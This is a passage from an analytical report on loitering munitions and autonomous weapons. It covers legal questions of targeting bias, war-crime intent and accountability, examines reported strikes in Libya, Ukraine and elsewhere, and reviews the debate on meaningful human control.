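Now suppose tests had shown that the software wrongly nominated as targets 1% of civilians from one ethnic group and 3% from another. The farmer belonged to the second group, and the commander knew the results.

Bruun and Bo argue against ignoring such a bias because of the duty to take precautions, which applies during planning as well as at the moment of attack. According to SIPRI's longer report, the duty arguably also covers software design, so developers who negligently used only images from Western media might already have fallen short of the required care. If people could have foreseen a bias and taken feasible steps against it, ignoring it may be a breach even if nobody intended the harm. Bruun and Bo conclude that reducing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

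This argument is persuasive in the commander's case, because he knew of a risk to a particular group and could have ordered longer checks, moved the search area or used another weapon. But it doesn't show that unequal error rates are unlawful in themselves, because the duty to take precautions protects each civilian from avoidable harm. If 3% were the lowest feasible error rate for the second group, and operators carefully verified every nomination, the gap might not breach that duty. Software that wrongly nominated 3% of both groups would treat them equally without making the farmer any safer.

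The experts SIPRI consulted also disagreed about how general a target profile may be. Some thought very general profiles could not satisfy the need to assess each person individually. Others stressed that IHL gives armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI itself holds that this discretion does not cover an unreasonable criterion that leads to foreseeable and systematic errors.

#### The ban on adverse distinction

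IHL also directly prohibits *adverse distinction*, which is unfavourable treatment based on race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion, birth or similar criteria. The ban clearly covers people in a party's power, such as prisoners of war. Guards would violate it if they denied some prisoners food because of their sexual orientation. SIPRI says the ban also covers indirect discrimination, such as serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules.

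Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also governs targeting. The part of Additional Protocol I on methods and means of warfare does not explicitly include it. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on the conduct of hostilities protect people who are not in the enemy's power. The farmer under the munition, unlike a prisoner, is not in the enemy's power.

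Supporters of the broader reading rely on customary law, which prohibits adverse distinction in the application of IHL. The targeting rules are part of IHL, so an army that verified targets carefully in one group's districts but carelessly in another's would be applying the law unequally. SIPRI cites French and Canadian military manuals that recognise the ban, but this does not settle whether the ban covers targeting. The customary wording seems to favour the broader reading, though states have said little about it.

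If the ban does apply, showing that 3% was the lowest feasible rate might not be enough. Under criteria that SIPRI takes from human rights law, the commander would also need an objective and reasonable justification for treating the second group worse than people in a similar situation. SIPRI says that even if the ban does not apply, the duty of constant care arguably requires states to prevent discriminatory effects in targeting. This argument is weaker because constant care is about sparing civilians, which supports lowering the 3% much more clearly than making the two rates equal.

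### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Kolasa notes that this duty covers loitering munitions. SIPRI suggests that reviewers check whether the training data represent the place where the army will use the weapon, and compare the weapon's results for different groups of people.

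Testing the software in towns could have shown a reviewer that most of the targets it nominated there were wrong, which tests over a trench line would not have revealed. A review that covers attacks on armoured vehicles at the front therefore does little to support attacks on people in a town, and a major software update may call for another review.

States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely find out whether anyone compared error rates between groups. A favourable review doesn't excuse a particular strike. The operator in the farmer example would still have had to look again, even if the army's lawyers had approved the munition for use in towns.

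### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

A breach of IHL is a war crime only if the accused had the required state of mind, and it is disputed whether recklessness is enough. A reckless attacker knows of a substantial risk of hitting civilians and accepts it, whereas a negligent attacker fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

Under Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness. In 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in the *Galić* case, while excluding mere negligence. After reviewing this and other cases, the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan conclude in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) that recklessness is enough for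 war crimes outside the International Criminal Court (ICC).

The case law is less uniform than this conclusion suggests. The same tribunal rejected recklessness as the standard for murder as a war crime. Hathaway and Khan cite a ruling of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, but it concerned people who plan, order or assist crimes, so it is weaker evidence about someone who carries out an attack.

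The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, normally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have held that this excludes recklessness. An operator who honestly believed that the farmer was a fighter would therefore have a defence at the ICC, however unreasonable the belief. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that the statute treats indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks as war crimes only if the attacker commits them intentionally in an international armed conflict. Hathaway and Khan argue that this high threshold suits a court of last resort and does not limit what national courts may prosecute. The statute supports this view by providing that it does not limit other rules of international law.

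The legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects to treating recklessness as a form of intent. He fears that any attack on a lawful target would then count as an intentional attack on civilians if the attacker knew that bystanders would die. Hathaway and Khan reject this inference. Their position seems right, because that attacker takes a different risk from the commander who knew that two nominations in three were wrong. The attacker has a lawful target and must weigh the harm to bystanders against the military advantage, whereas the commander was indifferent to whether his target was lawful.

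Under the *Galić* standard, that commander could probably be convicted. At the ICC, a prosecutor might argue that he knew civilian deaths would occur "in the ordinary course of events", a phrase from the statute's definition of intent. This may not be enough, since Bo understands war crimes in the conduct of hostilities to require direct intent.

The mental state that the law requires can decide whether anyone faces charges. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime, because none of the personnel had known they were striking a medical facility. The legal scholar Alex Whiting responded that, if recklessness were enough, prosecutors would ask whether officials had been aware of a substantial risk. He thought the typical case of recklessness would be a commander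 who had time to reflect but did not care whether a target was military or civilian.

Scholars also disagree about whether the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was a war crime. Pro-Russian separatists shot down the plane over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. They had probably mistaken it for a military transport. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that an honest belief that the plane was military rules out a war crime, while William Burke-White argues that the attack was a war crime if those responsible had not taken basic steps to identify the aircraft. Burke-White's test comes close to punishing negligence, which *Galić* excluded.

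### Operator, commander, developer and state

**The operator** approved the strike on the farmer and so clearly took part in it. If a munition loses its link and then selects a target, lawyers disagree about whether the attack is the user's act. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, such as failures to supervise, as people do less of the targeting.

Courts may also blame the operator for decisions other people made. Bo cites research on aviation, where control of flights shifted to automated systems but responsibility stayed with the pilot. If standing orders gave the operator four seconds to review each nomination, those orders partly caused the mistake. An operator who knew that most nominations were wrong and approved them without looking would have much less of an excuse.

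**The commander** answers for choosing the weapon, the search area and the time allowed for checking targets. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they *should* have known about. This is a lower standard, close to negligence, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly took the farmer for a fighter may not have committed one either.

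**The developer** is further from the strike in time and place. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer's work helped cause the crime and that its consequences were foreseeable. Bo warns that some AI methods are so opaque that a court may be unable to establish causation. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, which may be hard to prove if the developer finished the software years before the war. The case would be stronger against an engineer who knew that most nominations over this town would be wrong and hid this from the army. Bo notes that lawyers have also raised the possibility of charging officials who conduct weapons reviews.

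**The state** can be responsible without any of these convictions. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and, where the case demands it, liable to compensate for violations. The farmer's family would not have to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind, but they might struggle to find a court that would hear them.

State responsibility also suits repeated mistakes better than a criminal trial, which usually examines one incident. Hathaway, sole author of the reform section in her article with Khan, argues that expanding criminal liability would not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more weight on states' legal obligation to correct systems that keep producing avoidable mistakes. In the farmer's town, this could mean changing the search area or the four-second routine, whether or not anyone went to prison.

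### The accountability gap

Many critics argue that autonomous weapons create an *accountability gap*. A strike may kill civilians in a way that would normally be a war crime, but nobody involved may have had the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction. In a master's thesis, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims' Rights*, Rinaudo (2026) adds that such gaps can weaken victims' access to remedies.

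Heller replies that the law already leaves such a gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. The gap would therefore count against autonomous weapons only if it were larger than the one for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

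Bo responds that the gap is not inevitable. She attributes it partly to law that focuses on intended harm and to a lack of political will. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, since there are no good statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets, and armies mostly use people and software together. An operator's mistake may begin with how someone labeled a training image. Bo wrote in 2025 that no prosecutor had yet brought a war-crimes case over an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system, so all these arguments are partly predictions.

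Heller is right that autonomy did not create the defence of honest mistake. A soldier watching the farmer through binoculars could make the same error and rely on the same defence. But software makes it easier for each person to know only part of the problem. The engineer may know about the 3% false alarm rate but not where the army will use the munition. The commander may know the place but have seen only an average error rate, and the operator may have seen neither figure.

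Software could also make some cases easier to prove, because an army can measure the software's error rate before a strike, which it can rarely do for a soldier. A commander who had received a report that two in three of the software's target nominations would be wrong could hardly claim to have trusted it. But if the army never tested the software, the commander might still plead an honest mistake, which gives the army a reason not to test it.

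## What recorded strikes show

Whether a strike was lawful depends partly on what the attackers knew, but outsiders usually have only wreckage, a video and a list of the dead. Since 2020, a handful of strikes have become standard examples in the debate about autonomous weapons, and in most of them nobody outside the armed forces involved knows whether a person or a program chose the target. The evidence is much better for a series of drone attacks in southern Ukraine, where the operators watched their victims through a camera before striking them.

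### Libya in 2020

In March 2020, Libya's Turkish-backed Government of National Accord began an offensive from Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's troops. In a report published a year later, a United Nations Panel of Experts described the weapons involved. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs for the ICRC's online casebook.

The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between the operator and the munition. Many news outlets took this to mean that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time.

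The panel did not go that far. Its first sentence lists several kinds of weapon but does not specify which weapon hit which target. The second describes how the munitions were programmed, but munitions that can attack without a data link may still have had one throughout the battle. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted soon afterwards that the panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone.

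The casualties are unclear too. James Vincent, a journalist at The Verge whose article Rešlová also reprints, took the panel's remark about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces as a whole. But the remark follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them. If so, it gives little indication of how many people the munitions killed.

Two specialists whom Vincent interviewed read the panel's account differently. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it heavily implied that machine learning played a part in the attacks, because STM advertised that the Kargu-2's software could respond to vehicles and people. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, accepted that someone could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but saw no proof that anyone had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting,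 which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

McDonald's position is safer. STM's later statement that operators control the munition doesn't establish what one Libyan or Turkish crew did in 2020. Kallenborn noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so a witness on the ground could not have helped much.

On the boldest reading of the panel's report, a Kargu-2 selected and attacked retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. That would be important in the history of weapons, but the strike would not necessarily have been unlawful, because retreating soldiers generally remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are incapacitated. The panel said that Haftar's units usually "retreated in disarray", and some people might try to surrender during a rout, but the report's paragraphs on the Kargu-2 do not describe anyone doing so.

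### Nagorno-Karabakh, Sudan and the Middle East

Azerbaijan used the Harop in its 2020 war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. An operator normally picks the Harop's target, but the munition may also be able to attack radars without an operator. The wreck of a Harop in a town would not show whether an operator had picked the target.

The object hit might still help show whether the targeting was autonomous. A house, a bus or a parked car emits no air-defence signal, so if a working Harop dived into one, the likelier explanations are that an operator chose it, that an operator mistook it for something else, or that the munition missed. If it hit a radar beside an apartment block, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had looked at the building first. Harm in a populated area is therefore not in itself evidence of autonomous targeting, and with a munition of this kind it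 often suggests an operator's decision.

Videos that an attacker publishes are of limited help, because armed forces choose which ones to release. A clip of a munition hitting a launcher shows that the camera could see that launcher, but not what the operator saw on flights that hit homes.

The same caution applies to allegations from Sudan and the Middle East, where armed forces and armed groups have also used one-way attack drones. A crater in a market may establish the harm, and fragments may identify the weapon, but neither shows who selected the target. Reports about Israel's Lavender system do not provide that evidence, because Lavender is not a munition.

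### The V2U and the disputed Lancet over Kyiv

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service made one of the clearest official allegations of onboard target selection. It said the key feature of the V2U, a Russian strike drone in use on the Sumy front, was its ability "to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). If this is accurate, the V2U can do more than follow an object that an operator has marked.

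The service had examined the hardware and found a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computing module. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also lists a high-quality camera, a laser-based sensor, a satellite navigation module and a radio relay, and notes that many companies developing military AI use Jetson computers. Together these parts could support target recognition, but they could equally be used to navigate without satellites.

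According to Calibre Defence, Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, a communications specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, alleges that seven V2Us dived at cars and people in the market place of Velykyi Burluk, a settlement in north-eastern Ukraine. If software chose those targets, the attack may well have been indiscriminate.

But a person may have been flying some of the drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* explains that operators can steer the V2U manually through its camera, using the SIM card of a Ukrainian mobile network. The dive would have looked the same to a bystander in the market either way, but the legal questions would be quite different. Investigators would ask whether the person at the controls meant to kill shoppers or, if there was no such person, what the commander knew about the software before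 he sent seven armed drones towards a market.

The SIM card might help check whether an operator was steering the drone. A mobile network may keep records of when a card was connected and how much data it sent. If the drone sent no data during its dive, nobody could have been steering it over that network, although someone might still have used the radio relay. A steady stream of data would show only that an operator could have been watching.

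The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* is more sceptical about what such drones can do. It concludes that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target or adapting the software to a new environment, and generally need some communication with that operator. This conclusion covers the two armies' drones in general, so it could be right even if a few V2Us were choosing targets in trials.

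Other reports of AI-guided attacks rest on much thinner evidence. After pieces of a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, reportedly turned up in the centre of Kyiv, some observers concluded that AI had guided it there. They pointed to its coloured circles, which resembled those on V2Us, and to the distance, since the range usually given for a Lancet, about 50 kilometres, is the radius within which it has a stable link. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian AI drone reportedly reaches central Kyiv for the first time* gives both arguments but also mentions that the munition might have communicated through mesh modems or mobile networks.

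Beskrestnov then disputed that a Lancet could have reached Kyiv. RBC-Ukraine reports that he ruled it out, while an update to Khomenko's *Russian AI-Controlled Lancet Drone Reportedly Reaches Kyiv's City Center* says he called it unlikely. People were therefore arguing about whether software had controlled the flight before anyone had established that the flight took place. Painted circles are also poor evidence of what software a drone runs, and the reported Kyiv flight should probably carry no weight.

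### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest public allegation that onboard target selection has killed civilians concerns a strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a building next to it and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that explodes on impact. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided it. The report relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how they think the system works. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. Near the end of the flight, the software chooses to hit an object its developers have trained it to recognise,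 such as a propane tank.

On this account, the Molniya flies to a set place rather than waiting over an area for a target to appear, so it is closer to a one-way attack drone than to a loitering munition. The case is still relevant because a loitering munition could also have the disputed function of choosing an object without an operator.

Investigators had reason to believe that nobody was steering the drones, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no person controlled the dive by radio, but weaker evidence that software chose the target, since a drone without an antenna might follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

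The evidence for target selection comes from the drone's computing module, another Jetson Orin. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so experts could read its files. They found images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Only the code is directly relevant to whether a person or the drone chose the target. Nvidia confirmed that a module in the newspaper's photographs was its product, but it sells the same module to students and start-ups for many purposes.

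Outsiders have checked only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the module in each. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Intact drones are also an unrepresentative sample because they malfunctioned, and a drone that works as intended destroys much of the evidence.

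Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings are confirmed. Her caution seems right. Russia has probably tested drones that choose the object they hit, but it is less certain whether the software made a choice in the last seconds of this flight.

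El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish translation of the original article, describes the drone in its headline as "completely guided by AI". That description leaves out that somebody chose the petrol station, a decision that may have mattered more than any the software made.

Local officials told reporters that such drones had struck petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites, which suggests the station was chosen deliberately. If it served only civilians, it was not a lawful target, and software that recognised propane tanks perfectly would have made the attack worse. If it also supplied the Ukrainian army, it might have been a military objective, but the commander would have had to expect customers there and weigh their lives against the advantage of destroying it. In either case, the drone had no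 link to an operator, so nobody could call off the attack once people came into the camera's view.

The immediate cause of the deaths may have been a navigation error. The drone hit a neighbouring wall, not a tank, so it may have recognised its target correctly but failed to steer round an obstacle. Nobody has shown that the software mistook a person or a civilian object for something it was supposed to attack. The case may combine this error with an unlawful order and a missing abort, although newspapers present it as a machine deciding to kill.

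According to El País, some experts argue that weapons of this kind are safer than those with a human operator, while the ICRC strongly opposes them. One strike is not enough evidence to determine whether they are safer. That would require knowing how many such drones Russia launched at Zaporizhzhia, what each was meant to hit and what each did hit, and the same figures for human-controlled drones over a similar city.

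Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is running its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza says no deaths from these systems have been reported, but independent investigators have little access to Crimea, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has been killed.

### Operators who saw their victims around Kherson

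Since July 2024, Russian drone operators on the left bank of the Dnipro River have attacked civilians on the Ukrainian-controlled right bank, in and around the city of Kherson. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine has investigated these attacks in more detail than anyone has investigated the alleged autonomous strikes. A human was fully in the loop in these attacks, and the operators used their control to hit civilians.

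The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from the affected areas for its first account, *They are hunting us* (2025). It also examined more than 300 public videos of attacks and established where 124 of them had been filmed. It identified people in the videos, then interviewed them or witnesses to what had happened to them. By March 2025, Ukrainian prosecutors had counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured.

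The victims were walking dogs, waiting for buses, riding bicycles or driving to work. In January 2025, a 33-year-old man noticed a drone following him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive that wounded his leg in five places. Operators also attacked ambulances, and in some cases waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before releasing the explosive.

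Unlike the operator in the earlier example, who approved a strike after four seconds, these operators had time, a clear live picture and the ability to hold back. Most of the attacks took place in daylight and good visibility, and the operators sometimes chased people over long distances. The extra time helped them catch civilians, although it would have helped a careful operator to spare them.

The commission concluded that the operators could clearly see that their targets were civilian, and that the strikes were war crimes of intentionally attacking civilians. Because the strikes were widespread and systematic, it found that they also amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. A second account, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), extended the area of documented strikes from 100 to more than 300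 kilometres along the river and added a finding that civilians had been forcibly transferred. By then, local authorities had counted over 200 dead and 2,000 injured.

Few of these weapons were loitering munitions. Russian forces mostly used commercial drones, many made by the Chinese company DJI, modified to drop explosives. Those drones fly home and can be used again. Occasionally they used "suicide drones" that explode on impact, and Russian Telegram channels identified the VT-40 as one such model. An operator can fly a drone of this kind over a street in search of a victim and then crash it into that victim, which is also how a small loitering munition can be used, though many writers classify such short-range drones separately. The commission does not say how many people each type killed.

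The distinction makes little difference to what the case shows about human control. The commission found that all the types of short-range drone used in these attacks had live-streaming cameras, and the operator of a Harop or a Switchblade also sees the target through one. An army could follow every recommendation for keeping a person in charge of a loitering munition and still use it for attacks like these.

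The people running the Telegram channels, which the commission linked to the units responsible, also declared a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a "legitimate target", and wrote in one post that "any movement is a target". This rule would be grossly indiscriminate as a target profile in software, but here people applied it by eye, when they could see that the moving object was a minibus or an old man on a bicycle.

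Most of the victims were men, and many were older people whose limited mobility made it hard to escape. The commission's account mentions no target recognition software, though an investigator who saw only the casualty list might suspect that biased software had caused this pattern. The casualty numbers alone also do not show that the operators preferred to attack men. If four out of five people outdoors were men, an operator who struck at random would hit about four men for every woman. Older people may also have suffered more because many of them had nowhere else to go after younger residents left.

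The videos came mostly from channels that celebrated the attacks, so they cannot show what share of all Russian drone strikes hit civilians. They are still unusually good evidence of intent, because they show what the operator saw. The commission also examined Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians, but could neither confirm nor dismiss them because Russia gave it no access and did not answer its questions.

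Longer-range weapons with a video link can be used in the same way. UNN's *Enemy drone operators deliberately attacked civilians* reports Beskrestnov's account of an attack on a bus carrying miners in the Dnipropetrovsk region. According to him, operators were steering a group of Shaheds along a road by radio when the pilot of the first saw the bus and decided to attack it. The drone exploded near the bus, which crashed into a fence, and injured passengers began helping one another out.

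The version of the Shahed that Beskrestnov describes let a person look for a target along the way, whereas earlier ones flew to fixed coordinates. This brings it closer to a loitering munition and puts it under more human control. That control made the attack on the bus possible. Beskrestnov works for one side, and the drone's video would be the best check on his claim that the pilot recognised civilians.

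### What outsiders could check

Investigators could reconstruct the Kherson attacks because the drones had transmitted video and someone had published it. If a drone has no communications link, even the people who launched it may never see what its camera captured, unless the drone stores a recording and the memory survives the explosion. The strikes with the least human control are therefore likely to leave the poorest record.

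States could release several kinds of evidence about a disputed strike, and each would answer a different question.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Full video from the munition | What was visible, and for how long | Whether anyone was watching |
| Log of the control link | Whether an operator could still steer or abort | Whether the operator was paying attention |
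| Software and stored target profile | What the munition could recognise and attack | Whether the crew used that function |
| Mission settings | The search area and whether a strike needed approval | Why the commander chose them |
| Log of nominations and the operator's answers | What the software proposed and how quickly the operator agreed | Who the people on the screen really were |

Mission settings and link logs from Libya would show whether any Kargu-2 attacked while disconnected. The same records from Velykyi Burluk would show which of the seven drones, if any, a person was flying. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine already holds much of the hardware and could let independent specialists copy the modules and run the code on test images. The specialists might then learn whether the software selects among several tanks or only follows one that a person marked in advance.

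Investigators would also have to guard against tampering and selective release. An army could publish the last ten seconds of a video and withhold the previous ten minutes, which showed children playing beside the target. Complete files with matching timestamps from the munition, the control station and the radio link would be much harder to falsify than a single clip. Investigators would still need access to the site and the survivors to establish who died and what they had been doing.

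States have given outsiders little of this. Russia has left 41 of the commission's requests unanswered since 2022, its chair said in September 2026 (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, *UN*, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission of Inquiry* (2026) reports that the commission's next report found Russia's attacks on Ukrainian energy sites to be war crimes and crimes against humanity, but that the commission could not examine the effects of Ukrainian strikes on energy sites in the same depth because Russia would not let it in. The public record therefore contains far more detail about one side's victims than the other's, so comparing the two armies from it would be unreliable.

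None of the strikes described here has been shown to result from automation bias in the use of a loitering munition. To show this, an investigator would need evidence that the software nominated the wrong target, that the operator had the means to notice the error, and that the operator approved the strike because of the software's advice. In Libya and Zaporizhzhia, it isn't established that an operator received a nomination. Around Kherson, the operators' strikes can be explained without bad advice from software. The Patriot shootdowns remain much better evidence that automation bias can lead to deaths, though they involved a different kind of weapon.

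None of these strikes has been traced to group bias in a loitering munition's software either. A single strike could hardly prove such bias, because testing for it requires records of hundreds of civilians in each group. Armies that keep such records have not published them. The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that these errors are rare, because the forces that carried out the strikes hold the logs that could reveal them.

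## Meaningful human control and the limits set before launch

When a munition searches for targets without a working link, nobody can correct its mistakes in flight. People can still decide before launch what it may attack, where it may search and for how long. The debate about these decisions centres on *meaningful human control*, which means roughly that a person understands the use of force, can limit and stop it, and is accountable for it. Hardly anyone opposes such control, but few agree on what it requires.

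### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. In March 2013, a British minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without asking a person. The ministry considered this legal if someone could show that the system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other rules, though it expected that to be very difficult.

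Article 36 pointed out that someone sets some parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so setting parameters cannot be enough for meaningful human control. It called for such control over individual attacks. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object, what the mission is for and what effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

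The operator who approved the strike on the farmer after four seconds took a positive action, but had only a box and the word "fighter", with no indication of why the software had chosen that label. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives a starker example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else.

This account leaves unclear what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several target objects, so a commander could describe a six-hour search over a whole district as one attack and claim to have controlled it. The group answers that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human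 Control* likewise calls for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Both statements rule out the extreme case, but neither specifies how much ground or time one attack may cover.

### Human reasons and a person who understands

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control makes someone morally responsible for what a machine does. They adapt a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. From this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

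*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to spare children, the system has to act differently when children are present, and do so reliably across many situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It performed well, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that learned to recognise rocket launchers from pictures taken on forest tracks could similarly mistake a timber lorry for a launcher.

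*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility. Suppose the programmers know the software's limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. If no one else meets both conditions, the system is outside meaningful human control.

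Another scholar, Roorda, argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who plan properly will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and those who don't are to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an attack without making a decision just before it. But they doubt that commanders can currently judge everything the procedures would require of them, and an order to do so doesn't give commanders the knowledge they need. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, which includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained.

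Tracing is the more practical of the two conditions. An investigator could ask who knew the software's false alarm rate at the threshold used and in that kind of town. For tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people would have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability. They leave open the hardest question, which is what threshold would be reasonable.

They also accept that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, meets both conditions for meaningful control. By this standard, the Russian drone operators around Kherson had meaningful control over their attacks on civilians. Such control ensures that someone is answerable for a strike, but it does not make the strike lawful.

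### Limits that a commander can follow

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) set out measures that armed forces can use to keep control of autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon strikes in response to its surroundings, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. In their view, the user should still have "reasonable certainty" about its effects in the place where it will operate, and should exercise judgement over the specific attack. The table shows their three groups of measures, with added examples for loitering munitions.

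| Group | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Target type, area, duration, effects of the warhead, fail-safes | The munition searches two square kilometres for one type of radar, then ditches after 15 minutes |
| Limits on the situation | Use only where civilians are absent, exclusion zones, barriers, warnings | The crew uses it only over open sea, after warning ships away |
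| Human–machine interaction | Supervision, intervention, training | An operator approves each strike and can abort it |

The study grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts discussed fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They found no single combination of measures that suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most foreseeable uses need measures from all three groups, and that if one group is weak, the others must be stricter. They also warn that careful design and testing cannot replace judgement about the specific attack.

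This approach has a practical advantage over the other two accounts because a commander and a court can both check whether a munition was set to stop searching after 15 minutes, even if they disagree about whether control was meaningful.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics object that "meaningful human control" can mean almost anything. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* notes that many speakers leave out the reference to individual attacks, so the phrase might refer to control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The Harpy's crew controls whether to launch the weapon but not which radar it attacks. A government could therefore promise meaningful human control and mean only control over the launch. UNIDIR thinks several readings could be valid but asks people to specify what they want humans to control.

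The law of war has always relied on open-ended terms such as "feasible" and "excessive". Military manuals and court rulings have partly defined those terms over decades, but "meaningful" has no comparable history of interpretation.

*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) identifies a greater danger in how states set the standard for human control. International documents endorse such control without specifying how good it must be, so states decide this in practice through the systems they build and use. In air defence, this has often left operators a couple of seconds to decide. If Bode is right, "meaningful" could gradually come to describe whatever armed forces already do. That is a good reason for a treaty to specify limits on targets, area and time as well as requiring "meaningful human control".

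### Is such control possible at machine speed?

According to Bode, designers began to automate air defences in the 1960s because they thought human operators would react too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. A sailor cannot deliberate about each of a dozen missiles that will arrive within a minute. If meaningful control required deliberation about each missile, no ship could lawfully defend itself against such an attack.

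Boulanin and colleagues argue that where people are too slow to supervise a weapon, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to compensate. For example, a ship's defences might fire only at objects that move like missiles, and only in an area that the crew has warned civilian aircraft and vessels to avoid. People still exercise control, but mostly before the attack begins.

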